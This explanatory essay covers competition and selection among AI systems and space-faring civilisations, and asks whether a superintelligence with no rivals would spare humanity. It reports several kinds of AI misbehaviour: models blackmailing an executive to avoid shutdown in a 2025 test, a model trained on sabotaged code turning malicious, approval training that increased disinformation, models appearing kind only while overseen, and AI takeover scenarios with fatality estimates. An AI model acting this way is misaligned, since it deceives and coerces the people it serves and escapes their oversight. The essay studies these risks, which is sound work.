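| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

*All rows use the version of the training that included the customers', voters' or users' comments.

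The clearest result is that Qwen's false posts nearly tripled. Llama's became less common but remained more frequent than Qwen's. Both models used more populist language in campaign statements and wrote more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour. When El and Zou repeated the tests with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

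Real people also preferred the sales pitches written after training, choosing Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive outside the simulation. Very few of the pitches contained a false claim, so the result doesn't show that people like being deceived.

Here simulated customers did the selecting, which the objection to Hendrycks says people can do. But they saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so an attractive claim was at no disadvantage for being false. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know more and can punish invented facts, might reduce the problem. For example, a customer whose case wasn't made of the advertised material could return it and leave a bad review.

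Companies can block training that rewards some kinds of success. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models in the same way, the company's service rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

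## Competition for the resources of space

On Earth, customers, companies and regulators can influence which AI systems get copied. Colonists spreading from star to star might be beyond anyone's control, because orders from home would take years to reach them and they could have moved on by then. Some writers fear that selection among such colonists would favour those who care only about spreading.

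In 1983, by contrast, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons powerful enough to do it, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle the galaxy. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treated this as an example of astronomers relying on intuition about how societies behave, and offered a model of competing colonists instead.

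### Colonists selected for speed

In Hanson's model, colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds", ships that can each start a colony further out. Colonies have different aims and choose their own strategies. Nobody enforces property rights over the resources of unclaimed stars (the "cosmic commons"), so the first colonists to arrive keep them.

The colonists at the frontier descend from those who moved fastest, since slower ones find the stars already taken. A small difference in speed is enough, because a group that advances a millionth faster than the rest will be 100 light years ahead by the time the frontier has moved 100 million light years.

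Hanson showed that this selection would leave the leading colonists with nothing to spare. If two of each colony's seeds survived, on average, to found new colonies, some colonists could launch fewer seeds, but earlier or faster, and pull ahead while still replacing themselves. Their descendants would take over the frontier, and this would continue until only one seed per colony survived on average. By then, colonists would be using all their surplus resources to go faster, and any who kept some back for art, comfort or the care of others would fall behind.

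Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that turns kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fell behind still had their ancestors' values, they would hurry after the frontier rather than settle down and build something lasting. A region they had passed through might therefore look almost empty, and Hanson suggested this could be why we see no aliens, even if some once came this way.

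Selection needs many generations to work like this. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists go through a great many generations because they travel a short distance at a time. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Colonists who did this would need only a few generations, so selection would have much less opportunity to change them.

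Rules might also slow the race. In a March 1998 email discussion with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch rule-breakers would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that large regions might only need to race at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

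### What the winners might lose

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined how long competition of this kind might change minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves. They might replace parts of themselves with standard modules that did the same work better. Each replacement would make a mind more productive, but the result might be a highly efficient economy in which nobody was conscious.

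In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up everything that doesn't help them multiply. Play, friendship, art and love take time that a rival would spend working, so the most successful minds might do nothing but dull, intense labour.

Evolution produced beings who dance and tell jokes, but such behaviour might not survive. Bostrom suggested that some of it may have spread because it is hard to fake, and so is evidence of a healthy body or a quick mind. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily would not need to dance. Guilt might disappear for a similar reason, since a mind whose code others can read could make credible promises without it. Kindness to those who cannot repay it would be at even greater risk, because it uses up resources and may bring nothing back.

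Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could change which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing some and subsidising others.

### Expand first, spend later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, replied in 2012 that colonists with good values need not fall behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. The other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as it can. The first civilisation can copy the Locusts until it has reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then use its resources to create happy lives.

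The ships would have to carry instructions for this second stage. Since they would already carry huge libraries of engineering and astronomy, Shulman thought the instructions might add a billionth to their stored data and slow them by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the ships with the instructions would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year (less than four light days), which is far less than the difference luck would make.

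These patient colonists would also use up resources to travel faster at first, because each star they used up might let them claim many others. They would stop doing so as space filled and there was less left to claim.

Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a machine is a different problem from finding a patient human. He also thought that computers could resist mutation much better than living things do. Suppose a ship keeps three copies of its instructions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at any given point. If the ship follows the majority, its chance of being wrong at that point falls to about three in a trillion. Such checks protect the instructions from accidental damage, but colonists who learn new things could still deliberately rewrite them.

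### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalised the same idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical argument about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

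An "unaligned" AI pursues goals that conflict with people's. Christiano's assumption is that for every strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people competing with it has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run.

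If people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can do as well as the AI, all hundred competitors should expect equal shares, so people should still end up with 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. It works for a majority, but a minority can't always copy a majority's strategy. For example, favouring people who share your values helps less if there are few of them.

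People may also want to spend some of what they have now. If they invest only a tenth of their resources in the future, while the AI starts with 1% of all resources and invests everything, the AI's share of the investment is 1 out of 10.9, or about 9%. This is a large increase, but it happens only once if people invest at the same rate as the AI from then on.

Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true, but he considered it a good enough approximation to start from. He listed eleven ways it might fail, the first being that people might not be able to make AI pursue their goals at all. He also noted that a majority has options besides copying, such as stopping a minority from doing something harmful.

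Even if the assumption holds, it guarantees only an equal chance of influence. If two civilisations each have to burn 99% of their galaxies to keep up with the other, each ends up with half of space but has only 1% of that half left to use.

### How much a 1% handicap costs

Whether a small disadvantage matters depends on how long growth continues. Suppose a kind agent grows 1% more slowly than its rival because it spends a little on others. When the rival has doubled in size N times, the kind agent has doubled 0.99N times, so its size relative to the rival is 2^(−0.01N).

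| Rival's doublings | Kind agent's size relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 76 | 59% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 266 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

After 1,000 doublings the kind agent has lost 99.9% of its relative size. But nothing made of matter can double that many times. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶, so even a rival that began as a single atom would run out of matter after about 266 doublings. A rival that started with the Sun's mass could double only about 76 times. Power could keep growing after that if better designs got more out of the same matter, but such improvements probably have limits too.

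A civilisation spreading through space can't double at a steady rate for long, because it can only add territory at its edge. If its frontier moves 1% more slowly than a rival's, and the two never meet, its radius is 99% as large and its volume is only about 3% smaller (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). By the same rule, a wave of colonists moving at 79% of another's speed covers about half the volume, as Hanson noted.

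The loss is far greater if the two start close together. Suppose they are ten light years apart and every star belongs to whoever reaches it first. The civilisation that is 1% slower gets only a ball of space about 500 light years in radius, and its neighbour gets everything else. With Shulman's handicap of a trillionth, the radius would be five trillion light years. That is much larger than the part of the universe either could reach, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship can follow, so the two would divide the reachable universe almost equally. Shulman's reply works if good values slow a civilisation only very slightly, as he expected, or if its rivals start far away.

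Once space is full, the kind civilisation also has to keep its territory. Suppose two civilisations have equal resources, and capturing territory takes 100 times the resources its owner has used to defend it. Each can then protect itself with 1% of its resources. If attack and defence take equal resources, each has to use everything it has on defence. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, even that isn't enough. A rival that could seize 1% of the remaining territory every century would have half of the original territory in about 6,900 years, a very short time compared with the billions of years it takes to cross the reachable universe.

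### Races that agreement can end

In his 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked which versions of this problem would remain even if AI did all the work. He expects biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers. But kind people might be able to rely on machines to compete on their behalf, just as parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't need to be good fighters themselves. He also asked whether kind goals would still be at a disadvantage if researchers could make AI pursue whatever goals they chose.

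Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards. Two civilisations that both want to use galaxies may burn most of them in a race that neither wants, or two states may build arsenals that both would rather do without. This is a social dilemma, and a binding agreement can solve it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements because everyone would want one and better technology may make promises more credible.

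The second problem is agents with power-maximising values, which want growth and control of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines one that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for happy lives, or for paperclips, would regret the waste and might agree to stop. The power-maximiser is already doing what it wants, so other agents have nothing to offer it. Cooperating with it in the hope that it will reciprocate makes no more sense than cooperating with an agent that always defects.

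This seems right for an agent that values burning or racing for its own sake, but not for every agent that wants power. An agent that wanted to hold as many galaxies as possible would also lose by burning them, so it might accept a treaty that left it with more. It would still be a dangerous partner, because it would break the treaty as soon as it expected to gain.

Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival to make his point. The strategy-stealing assumption could hardly hold against every imaginable set of values, and many bad agents would have their own weaknesses. So it matters whether power-maximisers are likely to appear. He thinks there is some pressure towards them, because agents who first want power as a means and then come to value it as an end may gain an advantage. This resembles Schmookler's parable of the tribes, except that here the desire for power itself spreads.

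### Where copying a rival may fail

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might be a handicap. The most familiar is that a good agent may refuse to lie, steal or attack the innocent, even when a ruthless rival would do so. Some ways of competing are also harmful in themselves. If the most productive economy depended on workers who suffered, a kind civilisation could match it only by causing the suffering it wanted to prevent. People sometimes reply that free societies have outperformed dictatorships, but Carlsmith answers that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the many possible ways to organise a society.

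Kindness creates another handicap, because an agent that cares about vulnerable humans gives its enemies something to threaten. Christiano suggests that an AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and its human opponents would have no equivalent threat. He adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so humans could have the advantage instead. A small group could also threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything. A majority that wanted the world to survive couldn't credibly make the same threat.

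Preventing value drift, the gradual change of values from one generation to the next, also takes resources. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can use those resources for something else. Shulman's argument suggests that machines that only need to copy their instructions exactly would need little to prevent drift. A civilisation might need more if it wants, as Carlsmith hopes, to keep learning and to change its mind only for good reasons.

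Reckless agents may gain by not stopping to think. Suppose a civilisation waits 1,000 years to decide what it wants before launching ships at close to the speed of light. If it has no rivals and could eventually reach ten billion light years in every direction, it loses about 0.00003% of that volume by waiting. But if a neighbour ten light years away launches equally fast ships at once, the neighbour will reach every star first, including the cautious civilisation's own. Christiano worries less about recklessness, at least where it risks human extinction, because he thinks it's much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. But he was considering particular dangerous technologies, not a race to claim territory.

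Some values may also spread more easily through persuasion. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, which might win converts more easily than subtler aims. People with subtler aims couldn't copy this strategy without giving up what they believed.

### The dangers of limiting competition

If copying fails and the rival won't negotiate, the remaining option is to keep such rivals from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith mentions banning the creation of agents with power-maximising values, and enforcing limits on space colonisation, population growth, new technology and weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

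An authority able to enforce such limits everywhere would also have the power to do many other things. It might become a tyranny, or an incompetent government that nobody could replace, though its supporters usually imagine a wise one. Even a well-meaning authority could act like an old guild and shut out anyone with a better idea. Carlsmith also worries about a world that stops learning and experimenting. If its values were mistaken, nobody would be left to show that another way was possible.

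It's also not clear that such control could work. Selection acts on firms, customs, factions and programs at once, so the authority would have to watch for it at every level, including among its own officials. Within the authority, departments that sought larger budgets and more influence would tend to grow while the others shrank.

Despite this, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limiting competition a good deal, at least with power-maximisers. He accepts that this is the familiar problem of balancing freedom and control. If only a narrow range of values is dangerous, the limits might be narrow too. A rule against building power-maximisers would leave everyone else free to compete, much as a law against murder leaves people free to compete in business.

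### The case for accepting competition

Hanson is more willing to accept a competitive future. In a 2008 essay he wrote that our descendants' behaviour in space would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era, so he did not regard the wildfire as inevitable. But he has since argued that values have always changed between generations, and that preventing such change would take a world government powerful enough to be a serious danger itself.

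Hanson also thinks that life under intense competition could be worth living. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy of copied human minds that work most of the time and earn little more than it costs to run them. They still have friends, fall in love and take pride in their work. This picture is much happier than Bostrom's, largely because the copied minds keep most of human nature, which Bostrom worried that longer competition would remove.

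Carlsmith grants that power-maximisers would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and defeat one another, and that any mind that can model itself might turn out to be conscious. Their world might also be varied and inventive, as nature is, instead of repeating one design. He is less hopeful about love and friendship. Competition might reward cooperation between agents that are useful to each other, but he points out that this doesn't extend to the weak. A power-maximising world could therefore have a lot of cooperation without any kindness.

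A listener at the talk suggested that market competition might reward goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. If the agents with most of the money don't care about conscious beings, the market will serve those agents efficiently and leave everyone else with very little.

### Hostile aliens and the ease of defence

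Another listener asked what would happen if a civilisation limited its own competitiveness and then met aliens who had not. Carlsmith accepted that it would lose to fully grown power-maximisers, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. But he thinks the most natural explanation for why we haven't seen aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe is very big, so there may be nobody within reach. This is a guess, and a civilisation that relied on it would be depending on isolation, as the Moriori did. It could reduce the risk by limiting competition among its own members while staying well armed against outsiders.

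How much protection that would give depends again on whether defence is easier than attack. One reader of the talk put the chance that it is at about 80%. Stars are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first may be able to hold them with a small share of its resources. On that view, allowing unrestricted competition with power-maximisers would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But the same reader mentioned that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge.

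Strong defences would not help against everything. Some physicists think that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, destroying everything in its reach. If anyone could trigger this, a small group could ruin the universe for everyone else. The reader thought there was roughly a 40% chance that it was possible. Both percentages are rough personal estimates, and nobody has experience of war between stars.

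Other replies pointed out that easy defence has a serious drawback. A civilisation that launches ships before it has settled how to govern them may never be able to recall them. If one of its distant colonies became cruel, the ease of defence that protected kind colonies from conquest would also prevent them from rescuing the cruel colony's victims.

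## Would a mind without rivals be kind?

Suppose one agent has won every competition, or never had a competitor. It might be a machine more capable than everyone else put together. Weaker beings can't return its help or punish it for harming them, and it doesn't need their trust. It therefore has no reason based on reciprocity or reputation to spare them, and if it does spare them, it must be because of its own values.

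Economists simulate this situation with the dictator game, where the recipient has to accept whatever the other player gives. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People typically offer about 40% in the ultimatum game but give away only about 28% as dictators, so some of their generosity seems to come from fear of rejection. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) attributes dictators' gifts to a norm of equal division that people are uncomfortable breaking. Far fewer dictators give anything when they can also take the other person's money, as a mind without rivals always could.

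But having no rivals also removes a pressure against kindness. Hanson's colonists had to put everything into speed or fall behind, whereas a mind with no competitors can be generous without losing its position.

### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out that it ought to be kind. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, a final goal being something it wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve things. A brilliant machine could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

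The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. A breeder could produce a gentle dog or a vicious one of equal intelligence, but to predict which, you would look at what the breeder selected for. Similarly, Bostrom argued that we might be able to predict machines' goals if we knew what their designers wanted and how skilled those designers were, or if the machines were copies of human brains. He also noted that the thesis doesn't imply that it's easy to give a machine the goals we want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states a more modest version of the thesis, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it will care about human welfare.

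The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and morality may develop together. If learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests depend on each other, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent machine that lacked moral abilities. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A machine could write excellent essays on ethics even if its only goal was to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no reason to change it, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

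Another argument assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung answers that the third assumption only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who accept that assumption would conclude that the machine hadn't meant what it said.

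*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on biological grounds, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of animals, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes them kind, since a tiger's intelligence serves needs that include eating deer. Dung thinks current machines give some support to Bostrom. Engineers can train a network to pursue almost any reward, and some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points. He leaves open whether a machine could learn to solve a wide range of real problems if trained on such arbitrary rewards.

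### Was human kindness an accident?

If intelligence doesn't produce kindness, something else must have produced it in people. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that human kindness came from details of our history that machines won't share. He was responding to the hope that a young machine mind, trained among other agents and rewarded for treating them well, would come to care about them much as a child does.

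Soares reasoned that kind people left more descendants, presumably because they found allies and won trust more easily. But an agent could get the same benefits without being kind, by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its reasoning, or merging with its allies. The program FairBot, for instance, doesn't care about anyone but secures cooperation because other programs can read its code.

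Even a machine that came to care about others might do so in an unfamiliar way. Many details of human kindness could differ in a machine, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating end it. Empathy may also depend on how our brains work. People seem to understand other minds partly by using the same mechanisms that run their own, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. A machine might predict pain by a separate process, without feeling any.

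Soares also doubted that a kind mind would stay kind after examining itself. If a machine were nice only to people it could see and noticed the inconsistency, it might extend its niceness to people far away, or it might discard the whole habit as a quirk. The stronger impulse doesn't always win such conflicts. For example, someone who loves mocking opponents may stop because of a slight doubt.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, challenged Soares in the comments on another of Soares's essays. Christiano thought that a long list of accidents behind human kindness made humans less likely to be unusual. If ten separate influences each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have their own influences, and these would tend to average out. Machines also learn by imitating people, and their trainers reward them for appearing kind.

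Christiano was persuaded by one difference between humans and machines. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to get its benefits by calculation, while developers keep training machines as they become more intelligent. He accepted that a machine would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage. The choice of training tasks therefore matters even for a mind that will later have no rivals.

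### One part in a trillion

Christiano's main argument requires very little kindness. He considers a machine that cares slightly about whether existing weak beings get what they want. If the machine controls enough resources, even a trillionth of them might be plenty for those beings.

| What the mind controls | A trillionth of it |
|---|---|
| The world economy, at $100 trillion a year | $100 a year |
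| The Sun's output | About 20 times the energy people use now |
| A galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun | A tenth of the Sun's output |
| A billion such galaxies | The output of 100 million Suns |

Besides using energy, keeping people alive as they are could slow a machine down, because expanding its industry as fast as possible might make the Earth uninhabitable. In his comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that avoiding this would delay the machine by about a month. If it would otherwise spread through space at nearly the speed of light for ten billion years, a month's delay would reduce the volume it reached by about one part in 40 billion.

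By this calculation, caring at the level of a trillionth isn't quite enough, because it would justify a delay of only 29 hours. Caring at the level of a billionth would justify more than three years. A mind that cared at the level of a trillionth might wreck the planet and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. The loss from a delay also depends on how patient the mind is. If it valued each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about one part in 1,200.

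Soares argued that leaving people alone would also be risky for the machine, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could become a rival. One commenter replied that the machine could prevent this by assigning several artificial guards to each person, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

### A little sunlight

Even if a superintelligence could spare humans at little loss to itself, it would do so only if it wanted to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, made this point in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responding to people who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined a machine surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap big enough to light the Earth would deprive it of about one part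 in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight from a superintelligence. If a horse's work is worth £5 a day and its feed costs £8, its owner does better without the horse. A superintelligence could likewise find that the sunlight was worth more to it than anything people could make with that sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both continue to exist whether or not they trade.

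Yudkowsky later stressed that his claim was narrow. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth would have little to do with why he wanted it. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a mind that places no value on people won't leave a gap in its solar collectors, even if the gap would lose it very little energy, while a mind that values people slightly might. They disagree about how likely a mind is to have this slight concern and whether it would do people any good.

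### How a little care can go wrong

A mind that cares slightly about people may still give them none of its resources. Suppose it values a unit of energy at 1 when used to make paperclips and at a trillionth when used to help people. If these values stay the same however many units it uses, the mind will put every unit into paperclips. It would share its resources only if the first units spent on people were worth much more to it than later ones, as they might be if they kept people alive. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* makes this objection.

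Another reader gave an example that shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a machine loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives people, and gains 1,000 for each star it keeps. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up almost eight million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star, because keeping one earns more points, so it would protect people's lives and leave them with almost nothing else.

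A machine may also care about something other than what people want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways this could happen. A machine might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They conclude that few of the possible kinds of care would be useful.

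Soares doubted that even humans have the kind of care Christiano described. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would want to teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it asked for. Christiano replied that ordinary, kind people check with those they are helping and stop if the help is unwelcome. He didn't think a helper needed a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that people don't want to be killed. This is a good answer if the mind cares about what people want, but it is less reassuring if the mind cares about something that only resembles what people want.

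Another participant worried that ideas like "existing beings" and "preferences" might seem confused to a far more intelligent mind. People who made offerings to gods didn't feel they were becoming cruel when they stopped believing in them. But a mind that cares about people now has a reason to protect that concern as it changes. Bostrom argued that agents will usually protect their final goals, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the current ones. He made an exception for a goal so rarely relevant that storing it isn't worthwhile. A small concern for humans could become such a goal after the mind had left Earth, but this is unlikely while the mind is still deciding what to do with the planet.

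A stronger preference can also outweigh a mind's concern for people. If the mind values human survival at five trillionths of everything it could have, and turning the whole Earth into a computer at eight trillionths, it will build the computer. Tiny dislikes matter for the same reason that tiny kindnesses do, because harming people would take as few resources as sparing them. A mind with a little spite might keep people alive to hurt them. Christiano set spite aside and argued only that complete indifference is unlikely.

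### What people do with animals

People have almost unlimited power over other animals, so how they treat animals is some evidence of how a dominant mind might behave. Christiano thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weaker beings. A millionth of the world economy is about $100 million a year, and Americans alone give billions of dollars a year to charities for animals and the environment. People also protect pandas, which they enjoy seeing but get no other benefit from.

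But people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most people who eat chicken have nothing against chickens, and many would pay a little to spare them pain, but they want cheap meat more. A chicken would be better off with someone who didn't care about it and had no use for it than with someone who cared about it slightly but wanted to eat it.

The history of horses also supports both sides. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Soares notes that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. But people kept far fewer for enjoyment than they had once kept for work.

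Affection can also do harm. People who love pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Someone who cares about wild animals might want to remove the parasites that torment them, which would be kind to the animals but would alter nature. Similarly, a machine fond of people might want to improve them in ways they would hate.

The comparison is also weak because a single mind with one set of values might contain no minority that cares a great deal about animals. Humanity's spending on animals includes large gifts from such a minority, and campaigners can shame or outvote everyone else.

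### Minds trained on human writing

The AI systems people are building learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many examples of kindness and arguments for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a system trained this way is less likely to have a primitive understanding of morality or to misinterpret what people ask of it. This is a good reply to stories about machines that take a careless wish literally. But it doesn't settle what goals such a system will have, because human writing also describes cruelty, and a model can learn to predict a kind character without becoming kind itself.

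Developers try to go further by training models to act as a particular character. In its 2026 constitution, for instance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to care about the people they deal with and others whom their actions affect. Some evidence suggests that such training affects more than isolated answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that machines should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the character of someone who would secretly sabotage a user's code. Kindness might spread from a few examples in the same way, but the experiment also shows that narrow training can easily undo it.

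Dictator games offer more direct evidence. Every model in Li and Shirado's experiment gave something, with or without reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more when the researchers steered them towards sadness, a shift in the same direction as in people. Models without reasoning changed less consistently. The models may have absorbed some human sympathy, or they may only have learned how sad people behave in stories. As in the other games, small changes to a prompt can significantly change what a model does, according to *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025).

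The models were also dividing imaginary money. They behaved much worse in a 2025 test by Anthropic, in which a model working for a fictional company discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and both developers have since released newer models. Still, the result shows that a model that is generous in a dictator game can be ruthless when it has power over someone who stands in its way.

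No experiment has tested how a model behaves when people really have no power over it. Today's models work under developers who can retrain or replace them, so behaving kindly may serve a model's goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a machine that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It might have a quite different motive that leads to nice behaviour in the situations its developers can set up.

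### How likely is it?

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumed that machines whose goals conflicted with their developers' intentions had already taken all power. He thought there was about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply a 68% chance that such a motive would exist and be enough, close to the 70% he gave.

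His 85% includes motives other than kindness. For example, the machines might spare people because they expected to meet aliens who would trade for them. The machines would then be cooperating with another powerful party, and would no longer be entirely without equals. The reader who proposed the example with stars put the chance of any small motive at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance that it would come from the machine's own preferences at about 1%.

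Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance of human extinction after such a takeover. He expected about half of all living people to die, many of them from the takeover itself, before the machines were secure. Christiano likewise thought the most likely cause of death was fighting between powerful machines, when a few days' delay could decide who won. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that survival is possible but think it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone would die. These are all personal judgements. Greenblatt put the chance that the machines would have any small motive to spare people at about 85%, while the reader put it at 15% or less, which shows how little the evidence constrains such estimates.

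Even if people survived, they might not be free. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that machines with a slight regard for human welfare could keep people comfortable on a tiny share of the available resources, without people ever regaining control of their future. People would then depend on the machines continuing to care about them, and could do nothing if the machines stopped caring.
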